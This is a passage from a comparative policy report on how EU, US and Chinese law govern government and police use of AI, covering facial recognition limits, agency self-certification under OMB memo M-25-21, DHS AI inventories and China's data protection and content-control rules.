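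Statewatch, which monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, also argues that the Act does not protect people abroad who apply for visas. Article 2 covers affected persons only if they are "located in the Union", but it also applies to authorities established there. A ministry that uses AI to sort visa applications therefore has the same duties wherever the applicant lives, although an applicant in Lagos may find it much harder to enforce them.

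### Hungary's law against Pride

The difference between matching faces live and matching them afterwards became a political issue in Hungary. A 2021 child protection law, passed under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, restricted the depiction and "promotion" of homosexuality in content for under-18s. On 18 March 2025 parliament amended the laws on assemblies and on infractions (petty offences), as EDRi sets out in a legal analysis. The changes allowed police to ban Pride marches and fine participants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, counts three amendments, which parliament passed without public consultation.

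The same package allowed police to use facial recognition for any infraction, including joining a banned march or jaywalking. Previously, they could use it only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence, according to EDRi's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*.

EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* argues that this is real-time identification and breaches Article 5, because police could film marchers, identify them automatically and investigate them on the spot. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decisions, adds that prosecuting a misdemeanour is not one of the Act's exceptions. This is clearly correct, because attending a march is not among the 16 offences and a fine falls far short of a four-year sentence.

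The case therefore depends on whether the police match faces live or afterwards. A Commission spokesperson took the same view, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, thought the Hungarian law appeared to allow live use. EDRi describes surveillance based on footage "often recorded at public demonstrations", which could mean either. The Act's words about short delays support EDRi's position if an officer uploads a picture and gets a name while the march is still going on. But if police go through the video a week later and send out fines, Article 5 does not apply, and the Act's rules on recordings are not yet in force.

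The critics therefore have a strong case against a law that leaves police free to match faces live, but their case is weaker as proof that police did so at a particular march. Proving that would require records of when officers submitted the pictures and when they received the names.

In March 2025 the European Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it would not hesitate to act, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. In June nearly 50 human rights and digital rights groups asked the Commission to intervene before Budapest Pride, which went ahead on 28 June as a municipal cultural event. In September three groups called for infringement proceedings, through which the Commission can take a member state to court, according to ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025). Their immediate concern was another Pride march, in Pécs. The following year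 the Commission was still "assessing the reply" from the Hungarian authorities, the website TrueQueer reported. It has apparently announced no proceedings under the AI Act since.

Hungarian voters changed the situation before the Commission did, by replacing Orbán with Péter Magyar in the April 2026 election. That same month, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the child protection law infringed EU law. On 13 October, parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the provisions on homosexuality and transgender identity (Ellerton, 2026, *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*). The Orbán government had relied on those provisions to ban Pride, so police have probably lost their legal ground for a new ban.

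The facial recognition power may have survived. Neither Ellerton nor Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) mentions a repeal, and both describe changes only to the child protection law. If the power is still in force, Hungarian police can use facial recognition against people who commit any petty offence. No EU court has decided whether that breaches the AI Act.

### Countries that permit live matching

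Sweden has used Article 5's procedure as its drafters seem to have intended. The Swedish parliament approved a law that lets police use live facial recognition in cases of kidnapping, human trafficking, other serious crime and threats to life, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. The law was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, along with changes to Sweden's act on public access and secrecy.

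Germany had gone less far by that summer. The Bundestag voted in July for a law allowing the federal police to use live matching, but too few members were present for the vote to be final, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*. The bill still needed a confirmed majority after the recess and then approval by the Federal Council, which represents the states. The bill covers urgent danger to an individual or to the state, but Article 5 has no general exception for danger to the state, so the police would have to show a threat to people's lives or safety, a terrorist threat or another permitted purpose. Critics expect a challenge in the Constitutional Court, but the broadcaster DW notes that this could take years, and police could use the law in the meantime.

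In July 2026, the Italian government was advancing legislation to expand police use of facial recognition in public spaces, according to the OECD's *Italian Government Faces Backlash Over Expanded Police Use of AI Facial Recognition* (2026). Opposition parties and privacy advocates objected that its judicial oversight was too weak. If the final text allows police to use live facial recognition without approval from a court or independent authority, that use would breach Article 5.

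### Do the police need these exceptions?

Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reports that a cross-party majority in the European Parliament had voted for a total ban on live matching, while governments wanted exceptions for police. The strongest argument for the governments' position is the search for an abducted child. Officers cannot watch every camera in a large city, and the child may be in another country by the next morning. Software that checks all the cameras at once could save the child's life, but a total ban would forbid that search even with a judge's approval. In cases like this, the exception seems justified when weighed against its drawbacks, provided that police switch the system off afterwards.

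That argument supports live matching to find victims much more strongly than it supports the other exceptions. It does not justify emotion recognition in interviews, where a wrong reading could make an innocent person look like a liar, or leaving impact assessments out of a closed register.

Statewatch largely objects to who shaped these rules. It obtained hundreds of pages of documents from EU institutions, agencies and working groups, including material on the European Clearing Board, a little-known body of police officials from the member states. Statewatch says the board worked extensively to weaken the Act's safeguards. Police forces have claimed credit for many of the exemptions. Officials are also preparing to build new tools. One project is mapping photographs, videos, voice samples and text from the web that agencies could share to train AI. Europol is building a separate test environment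 and hopes to train tools on the data it already holds. Its priorities include voice print analysis.

These documents are good evidence of what police wanted and of how little public debate took place. They are weaker evidence of harm, since much of the technology is still in development and consulting police about police software is not improper in itself. Statewatch researcher Romain Lanneau warns that forces will "self-assess the legality" of their experiments. That is a fair description of crime prediction, where the force will usually be the first to judge whether a score rests "solely" on profiling. It also fits searches of recordings, where officers decide whether a search counts as a first identification and so needs no approval. It is wrong for live matching, at least on paper, because a court or independent authority has to approve each use.

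## US federal rules and agencies that judge their own AI

A US federal agency that wants to use face recognition without the usual safeguards generally needs approval from one of its own officials, whereas police in the EU need approval from a court or an independent authority for live face matching in public places.

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's. Most federal agencies instead follow a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending and management. OMB's director issued the current version, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), in April 2025 to replace a 2024 memo, M-24-10. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to apply safeguards to the uses that most affect people's rights and safety. The memo gives the public no rights, so anyone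 harmed by a tool used without the safeguards must find another law to sue under.

### Bodies and systems outside the memo

M-25-21 does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, a term taken from a statute on information security. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to senators for the Brennan Center for Justice, Patel (2023) points out that the term covers all intelligence activities and classified systems. The American exclusion depends on which computer system the AI belongs to, whereas the EU's depends on the purpose of each use.

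Intelligence agencies have a further exemption. Even for AI outside national security systems, they do not have to apply the safeguards or publish an inventory of their AI, although the memo encourages them to adopt the safeguards. The exemption covers the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), as well as the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which, according to Patel, compiled dossiers on racial justice protesters in 2020.

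The Defense Department must apply the safeguards to its ordinary AI, but it does not have to list individual uses, so outsiders cannot see which systems it treats as ordinary and which as national security systems. The memo's definition of an agency excludes contractor-run government laboratories, including those doing defence research.

Some of these exemptions come from Congress rather than OMB. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 exempted the intelligence agencies entirely and excused the Defense Department from keeping AI inventories. Other agencies must publish their inventories, but only as far as is practicable and consistent with protecting privacy, national security and "sensitive law enforcement" information.

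### How an agency avoids the safeguards

An AI use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For such uses, the agency must test the tool before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it and keep humans in control. It must also offer people a review or appeal where appropriate and let the public comment. An independent reviewer must check the impact assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency.

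The memo lists 15 categories of AI use that are presumed to be high-impact. They include identifying criminal suspects, forecasting crime, monitoring social media, matching faces in public places, assessing the risk posed by foreign visitors, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants. An agency has four ways to avoid applying the safeguards to such a use or to keep it from public view.

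| Route | Who decides | Grounds | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Determination** that the use is not high-impact | An "appropriate agency official", in writing | The output is not a principal basis for a significant decision | The agency's chief AI officer; OMB on request; the public through a summary |
| **Waiver** of one or more safeguards | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | The safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | OMB within 30 days; the public through a summary |
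| **Pilot** | The chief AI officer certifies it | The project is limited in scale and duration | The agency, which tracks certifications centrally |
| **Withheld inventory entry** | The agency | Law or policy protects the information | The memo names no outside reviewer |

Agencies have to publish the summaries only "to the extent consistent with law and governmentwide policy", so they can withhold these too.

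The easiest way for an agency to avoid the safeguards is to determine that a tool is not high-impact. Unlike a waiver, a determination doesn't require a risk assessment specific to the system or a new certification every year, although the chief AI officer can reopen it at any time. An official who doubts that a tool can meet the safeguards therefore has a good reason to conclude that it is not high-impact. The memo is also inconsistent about reporting, because its text requires agencies to send determinations to OMB on request, while a table at the end lists them among the things that agencies report every year.

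Most determinations depend on the phrase "a principal basis", which M-25-21 does not define. The legal website Just Security, analysing the same phrase in the earlier rules, argued that it covers any important factor in a decision, even if other factors matter more. It found that the Department of Homeland Security had read the phrase more narrowly. The list of presumed uses doesn't clarify the phrase, because it too covers only AI that serves as "a principal basis" for a decision.

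Hiring shows how much discretion agencies have in judging their own AI. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the stricter "high-impact" category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact. The advice is consistent with M-25-21 if an official weighs each application. But if a program scores 500 applications and the official reads only the top 30, the program has in effect rejected the other 470.

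There are practical reasons to let agencies make these judgements. The categories are so broad that, without a way to exempt some uses, an agency might need an appeals process for software that merely sorts files. Agency staff also know best how officers use a tool. But the same staff usually want to keep the tool, and M-25-21 does not require anyone outside the agency to approve their conclusion.

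### What governs national security systems

Until June 2026, a public document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set limits on AI in national security systems. It accompanied President Biden's memorandum NSM-25. The framework banned some uses, named others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing their risks, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by EPIC, an American privacy group.

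On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful ...". It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. Like M-25-21, it gives nobody a right to go to court.

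A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to the laws that already prohibit it. The harder question is who decides what those laws allow. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum leaves this question open (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons had raised the same question.

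NSPM-11 left the detailed rules for AI in these systems to a later governance policy. It gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue the policy, until 3 September 2026. A classified annex was due by the same date. The policy should match the rules for civilian systems, such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". It must include reporting requirements, but NSPM-11 does not require anyone to publish it.

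The government is stricter about cybersecurity than about AI governance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* sets cybersecurity requirements for national security systems that equal or exceed those for other federal systems, while NSPM-11 allows AI governance requirements weaker than the civilian ones. One explanation is that a hacked system endangers the agency itself, while a badly governed AI tool mostly endangers other people.

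The public can read NSPM-11's general principles but not its annex. M-25-21 refers agencies to older public documents, including the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. These documents may become outdated, because NSPM-11 ordered a new version of the weapons directive and required agencies to revise their other policies.

Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum to the Trump one, because both keep humans in the chain of command responsible for AI. He doubts, however, that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies very little guidance on protecting rights, and that it refers to the privacy of American "citizens" although noncitizens in the country have rights too. Horowitz may well be right about continuity inside the agencies,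 but outsiders have lost a public list of banned uses that they could compare an agency's conduct with, and NSPM-11 contains nothing as specific.

### Homeland Security's inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) best shows how M-25-21 works in practice, because it does a lot of policing but must still publish an inventory. It includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

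Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 AI uses in the 2025 inventory that DHS published in late January 2026. Of these, 86 were in law enforcement, including 49 at CBP and 29 at ICE. DHS classified 35 of the 86 as high-impact, so the memo's safeguards did not apply to most of its law enforcement AI.

FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) covers only active uses, which probably explains its lower total of 205. DHS classified 51 of them as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". For the last group, DHS's usual reason was that the tool only supported a decision.

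One of the 46 is Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), a tool from the data company Palantir that uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from warrants and criminal records. DHS argued that ELITE's output was only "normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and was not a principal basis for any significant decision.

M-25-21 gives DHS some support here. According to one of its footnotes, an agency can use AI within a high-impact process without the AI's output being a principal basis for the decision. If ELITE only cleans up an address that an officer then checks, the determination seems reasonable. But if officers rely on its output to decide which house to visit, an error could send them to the wrong home. On Just Security's reading, the address would then be a principal basis for the visit. The one-sentence justification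 does not show how officers use the tool in practice.

**Mobile Fortify** is a phone app that officers use to compare someone's face or fingerprints with government records. DHS agreed that it was high-impact. ICE and CBP had been using it since May 2025, but the January inventory showed that ICE had not finished its impact assessment or its plans for monitoring harm to privacy and civil liberties. ICE also had not set up a fail-safe or a way for people to contest a result.

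That was not yet a clear breach. M-25-21 requires agencies to complete the impact assessment before deployment, but it also gave them a year, until 3 April 2026, to document all the safeguards. After that date they had to stop using any high-impact tool that did not comply. If ICE had not completed the missing safeguards by then and had no waiver, it should have stopped using the app.

DHS missed the April deadline and updated its inventory in July. By then it had filled in most of the risk management sections for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked what had happened between April and July to the tools with missing information. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. The late update alone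 does not show whether DHS completed the safeguards on time but published them late, or kept using tools that it should have stopped using.

Some of the July changes removed tools from the safeguards. CBP reclassified its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool as not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted the risk information it had published in January. ICE moved a licence plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to the pilot stage, where small, short projects are exempt from the safeguards. ICE also deleted the reader's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". Tom Bowman, also of CDT, complained that the file on a system contains less information as soon as DHS decides the system is less risky than it first thought.

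DHS did explain one of its downgrades, which involved a database that officers use to screen visa applicants, with face recognition to detect fraud. It described the database as an advanced search function. That reason is debatable, but outsiders can at least challenge it.

Other changes went in the opposite direction. The Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine, a screening tool, was raised to the high-impact category, though DHS called the appeal process "not applicable". ICE added details about a translation tool used in immigration interviews, including its supplier and risks. The update also showed that the tool had been in use since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

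ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One screened job applicants' résumés. The other, Hurricane Score, had been used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants with pending cases were to abscond. The deadline may have contributed to these decisions, but Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that Hurricane Score hadn't worked as ICE intended.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The missed deadline and the unexplained downgrades support this conclusion. But most of what critics know about these failures comes from the inventory itself, and an intelligence agency could make the same decisions without publishing anything.

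### Tools missing from the list

An inventory can only reveal problems with the tools it includes. Internal records show that ICE operated about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23 (Mackler, 2026, *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*). Three immigrant rights and legal groups sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act.

Anyone who relied on the public list would have seriously underestimated ICE's use of AI, but the gap does not prove that ICE broke the law by leaving out the other 19 or so tools. The 2022 Act lets agencies withhold sensitive law enforcement information, and some of the missing tools may have qualified. The two lists may also count different things, since an internal list can include tools that are idle or still in development, or count two tools where the inventory counts one use.

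Idle tools might explain only part of the gap at ICE. CBP had about 75 AI systems in the same set of records, and 62 were active. If the proportion was similar at ICE, about 35 of its 42 tools were active, which still leaves a gap of 12. CBP's gap has nearly closed, since its public page now lists about 60 active uses. That makes it harder to argue that an agency doing this kind of work must keep a large part of its list secret.

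In February 2025, the DHS inspector general found that the department had initially omitted 66 AI uses from its mandatory reporting, including ICE's face recognition system, according to Nextgov/FCW. Poor record-keeping is therefore at least as plausible an explanation for part of the ICE gap as deliberate secrecy. Settling the matter would require checking ICE's reason for omitting each missing tool.

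Mackler overstates the gap when she writes of agencies that disclose only a small fraction of their tools, because ICE had listed more than half of its own. Her stronger point is that DHS decides for itself which systems are too sensitive to disclose. The ICE figures predate M-25-21, so they are better evidence about the inventory law than about the current memo.

The released records also show that US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the part of DHS that decides asylum claims, uses software to flag applications for extra scrutiny. The agency expanded the software nationwide before anyone had approved the privacy assessment that a 2002 statute requires. It does not tell applicants when the software flags them, and officers need special permission to raise the software's findings at interview. An applicant is therefore unlikely to discover a mistake in time to correct it.

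### The Justice Department's "sensitive" tools

The Justice Department has applied the exclusion for sensitive information broadly. Its 2022 inventory was one page long and listed a single use of AI, a system that helps the FBI process crime tips. It omitted face recognition, although the FBI had used it for almost a decade and federal auditors had reported that the Drug Enforcement Administration, the firearms bureau and the US Marshals used it too. The 2023 inventory added a few uses but still left out face recognition and licence plate readers.

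The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, then reviewed the inventories. It found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 agencies but concluded that the Justice Department had met every requirement. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) reports GAO's explanation that the department had judged the missing programmes "sensitive" and that no outside body had to review that judgement. The department therefore complied with the rules even though it omitted its most important tools.

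The committee, which Congress set up to advise the president, proposed a narrower exclusion in February 2024. Agencies would start from a strong presumption that they should disclose every law enforcement use of AI. They could withhold only details whose release would substantially undermine an ongoing investigation or put officers or the public at risk. They could not hide the existence of a tool or the general circumstances in which officers use it. The chief AI officer would have to approve each exclusion in writing, subject to oversight.

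An assistant police chief from Miami, executives from Palantir and the face recognition company Rank One Computing, and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union helped prepare the proposal. It is therefore hard to dismiss as uninformed about policing.

Its strongest argument is that agencies had already disclosed some of the tools elsewhere. The FBI, for example, had published a privacy assessment of its face recognition system in 2019, so leaving the system out of the inventory did not hide it from criminals. The existence of some police tools may still need to be kept secret, since suspects who learned that the police could break into a particular kind of phone might switch to another. The committee therefore goes a little too far when it finds such a tool hard to imagine. But these cases justify only a few documented exceptions, which would not include face recognition or licence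 plate readers.

M-25-21 does not contain the committee's test and leaves the scope of the inventories to separate OMB instructions. The Justice Department has nonetheless become much more open since 2022. Its 2025 inventory has 315 entries, 188 of them active, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Law enforcement accounts for 62% of deployed uses. The department acknowledges withholding some information because of "recognized information sharing restrictions", a reason too general for readers to judge whether it withheld too much.

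### Frontier models and Congress

These rules all concern how agencies use AI. In June 2026 the administration also began to regulate the most capable commercial models, through Executive Order 14409 and a framework based on it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the government had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to its text or whether companies could share their models with foreign governments.

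Unlike with a closed police register, the public cannot read the rule itself. Nobody outside the arrangement can tell whether it treats a model built by a government laboratory, or one adapted by a company for an intelligence agency, like a model for sale to the public. In September the White House added another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

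Members of Congress have proposed more open rules, but these would apply mainly to companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and another would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An agency that bought a model would benefit from these checks. But a rule about release does not naturally apply to an agency that builds a model for its own classified use, so a bill would have to cover that case explicitly. Checks on a model before release also would not establish when ICE must let someone contest a face match.

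Congress could bind government users more directly through the annual defence and intelligence bills. Nguyen wants those bills to include the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and NSPM-11's rules on testing and accountability. A later president could not then rescind these provisions with a memorandum, as Trump did with Biden's. The agencies would still decide for themselves what is lawful unless Congress also defined the forbidden surveillance and gave someone outside the agencies access to their files.

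## Chinese rules and the freedom they leave the state

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI exclude most government use without a clause like the EU's exclusion for national security. Under Article 2, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. They do not apply to a police force that has a chatbot summarise witness statements, because this use does not provide a service to the public.

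Companies have the same freedom, because Article 2 expressly excludes enterprises, industry associations, research institutions and public cultural bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The list doesn't name ministries or police forces, but it ends in "etc.", and the article's opening sentence would exclude their internal use anyway. The rule therefore treats a bank's internal chatbot and a police force's the same way, although a mistake by the police can lead to someone being detained.

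The measures define a provider as any organisation or individual that supplies a service such as a chatbot to the public, so on paper a city that runs a chatbot for its residents has the same duties as a technology company. The American memo M-25-21, by contrast, regulates what agencies do with AI and not what companies sell to the public.

Providers must use lawfully sourced training data, take steps against discrimination, label images and video, and handle complaints. They must also uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

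Many of these rules concern what the public reads and sees, which helps explain why they don't cover internal use. A model that only civil servants use can't spread a rumour online, and Article 3 commits the state to promoting innovation as well as security. But this doesn't explain well why the duty on discrimination also excludes internal use, since a model that ranks welfare applicants can put people from one region at the bottom of the list even if the public never reads its output.

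### What binds state organs

The welfare office in that example still has to follow the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021. Article 33 expressly applies the law to state organs (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021). State organs must stay within the powers that other laws give them and may not handle more data than their duties require. They must assess the impact before they handle sensitive data, such as faces, or use personal data in automated decisions. Anyone seriously affected by an automated decision can demand an explanation and refuse the decision if a computer made it alone.

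State organs can handle a person's data without consent when this is necessary for their statutory duties. They normally have to tell the person, but Article 35 lets them skip notice if another law requires confidentiality or makes notice unnecessary, or if notice "will impede" their duties. The last exception is a form of self-certification, because the article does not require an organ to get anyone's agreement before deciding that notice would impede its duties.

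The law also doesn't require the organ to tell the person once the reason for silence has passed, although it does require late notice after an emergency. When the organ may stay silent, people also lose the right to see and copy their data. The clause isn't limited to criminal investigations, where police can't warn a suspect that they are tracing his phone. A tax office or a housing bureau could rely on it too. Linklaters' *Data Protected PRC*, a law firm guide, lists a further exemption for government statistics and archives, where other laws take precedence if they have their own rules on personal data.

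The law's penalties for companies and state organs differ more than their duties do. A company that seriously breaks the law risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual revenue. For a state organ, Article 68 provides only for an order to correct the problem and discipline for the officials responsible. Either the organ's superior or a data protection regulator can give the order, so a city police bureau's provincial superiors can handle a violation without an outside regulator. Public bodies also face lighter penalties under the EU's AI Act.

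China also has no single, independent data protection authority. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinates data protection, and other departments supervise it in their own fields. The police are among the departments that supervise facial recognition, so they could end up handling complaints about their own use of it.

People can also go to court. Article 69 requires whoever handled the data to compensate anyone harmed, unless the handler can prove it was not at fault. Article 70 lets the procuratorates, China's prosecution service, sue when a violation affects many people. Neither article excludes state organs, but prosecutors work with the police every day, and we can't tell from the wording how willing they are to sue a police bureau.

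### Cameras and facial recognition

Article 26 of the same law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them. The operator must put up a clear sign and may not use the images for any other purpose without each person's separate consent. A department store that wants to recognise its regular customers would need consent from each of them. The police need no exemption from this rule, because public security is already their purpose.

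A 2025 State Council regulation sets detailed rules for camera networks. *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (Backer, 2025) reprints it with a summary by Laney Zhang of the Law Library of Congress. Government departments install the cameras on streets and squares, and the operators of places such as shopping centres, hospitals and stations install their own. Nobody may put cameras in hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets or changing rooms. Operators must register their systems with the local police within 30 days and keep footage for at least 30 days.

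Under Article 20, state organs can view and copy this footage to enforce the law or deal with emergencies. They must stay within the powers and follow the procedures set out in other laws, and take no more than their duties require. The regulation itself does not require a judge or an independent authority to approve a request, and it sets no minimum for the seriousness of the offence.

The regulation requires the operator of a shopping centre's cameras, for example, to log who retrieved footage, which office they came from, what they took and why. If an officer copied a video to follow a former girlfriend, the evidence would be held outside the police station. That is a better record than the AI Act provides when an intelligence service informally lends its face matching program to the police. However, the police inspect the operator's compliance, and the regulation gives the person in the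 video no right to read the log.

The police must "strictly" supervise their own conduct, and anyone may report an abuse. If an officer breaks the rules but the act is not a crime, a higher police body or another competent department orders a correction and disciplines those responsible. An operator who refuses to register faces a fine of up to 10,000 yuan.

In Beijing, even "sensitive" organisations must register their public security video systems. The Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's notice on how to register, *北京市公安局关于开展公共安全视频图像信息系统备案工作的公告*, lets them file on paper instead of online.

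China's State Council presents the regulation as a way to protect privacy while safeguarding public security. Backer similarly reads it as a framework for balancing the two, but points out that it covers only images and does not regulate where anyone puts microphones.

The rules on facial recognition came two months later, on 1 June 2025. As worded, they apply to the police. CSET's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), an English translation from Georgetown University, shows that they cover all use of the technology in mainland China except for research and training algorithms. CSET calls this exception a loophole. Both companies and state bodies can use it, although the Personal Information Protection Law still applies to the training data.

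However, other laws or national rules can override several of the duties, and these often favour the state. The table compares how the measures and the Personal Information Protection Law together apply to a shopping centre and a police force.

| Duty | Shopping centre | Police force |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people before processing their faces | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Yes, unless the law requires secrecy or makes notice unnecessary, or notice would impede police duties |
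| Get each person's consent | Usually | Not where the processing is necessary for a statutory duty |
| Assess the impact beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| Keep face data on the device | Yes, unless the person consents or a law or regulation provides otherwise | The same |
| Offer another way to prove identity | Yes, unless national rules provide otherwise | The same |
| File with the provincial cyberspace office on reaching 100,000 stored faces | Yes | Yes |
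| Consequence of a serious breach | Fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue | Correction order and discipline for officials |

A big city's police force would quickly pass the threshold of 100,000 faces that triggers the filing requirement, and the measures do not exempt it. But they don't require the cyberspace office to publish the filings, so outsiders can't check whether any police force has filed.

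Suppose Chinese police wanted to match every face in a railway station against a photograph of an armed robber, as in the earlier European example. The equipment would have to be necessary for public security, and the police would need a sign and an impact assessment. But the measures lack the two main limits in the EU's Article 5, a list of offences and a requirement for a court's approval. Other Chinese laws on criminal investigation may add conditions.

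The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the measures jointly with the CAC. Wang (2025), in *New Rules on Facial Recognition Released*, reports that a CAC official justified them by the close link between facial recognition and the security of face data, which had drawn a lot of public attention. The CAC had published a draft in August 2023, and Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) says that it then made changes to avoid restricting the technology excessively. The final text is therefore a compromise between privacy and the interests of several users who wanted freedom to use the technology, including businesses and the police.

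### News licences

Article 2 of the Interim Measures also leaves news, publishing, film and art to any separate state rules on using generative AI in those fields. For news, the most important separate system is licensing, which covers anyone who offers news online in China. The rules define news broadly enough to include reports and comment on politics, the economy, the armed forces and sudden events. Only approved news organisations, which the Communist Party and the state control, may gather and publish original news, though other licensed websites can republish it. An outlet's licence number often appears at the foot of its website, as on the provincial broadcaster Guizhou Radio and Television's copy of CCTV News' *从严整治利用AI制作发布涉军虚假信息，典型案例公布* (2026).

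The licence depends on who publishes, not on what tools they use. A licensed broadcaster can use AI to help write or present a news report. A blogger who used the same software to report on the same factory fire could break the licensing rules even if every word was true. The bans on false information apply to licensed outlets too, but the licensing rules reserve the lawful production of AI-made news for outlets that the state controls.

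State-run Hunan Economic Television had two AI-generated anchors, Sheng Sheng and Shuang Shuang, read an official news programme, according to the China Media Project. Viewers saw the caption "AI generated" and complained, thinking that AI had also produced the news. Two days later the station was still using the AI anchors, but the caption now described the content as not AI-generated, to vouch for the reporting.

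Fake stories illustrate the official case for controlling news. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* describes viral stories that the internet authority singled out in a warning about AI-made disinformation. One put the mortality rate of the generation born after 1980 at 5.2% in 2024, and another reported that a fruit seller in Shandong was fined 1.4 million yuan for lacking a business licence. A licensed publisher has an address and something to lose, which gives it a reason to check such stories. But when a false story comes from an official source, few people may lawfully publish a correction.

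### Who the campaigns punish

The CAC, which is also the office of a Communist Party commission, does much of its enforcement in campaigns that last a few months. In April 2025 it began one against the misuse of AI, and by 20 June it had dealt with over 3,500 violations involving AI products, according to *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025). In February 2026 it announced action against accounts that had posted AI content without a label, according to *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (TechNode, 2026).

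A bigger campaign started in April 2026. *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists among its aims curbing disinformation, protecting minors and removing "digital swill", the regulator's term for muddled, low-grade AI content. Xinhua's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026) gives results for the first phase, and its *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) gives results for the second. The most recent figures, on accounts that impersonate celebrities, are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026).

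| Announced | Main targets | Accounts penalised | Items removed | Products, sites and apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2025 | Misuse of AI, including deepfakes | Over 3,700 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,500 violations |
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | 13,421 | Over 543,000 | Not given |
| 6 July 2026 | Unregistered models, weak filters, poisoned data, missing labels | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million | Over 14,000 |
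| 2 September 2026 | False or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million | Over 2,400 |
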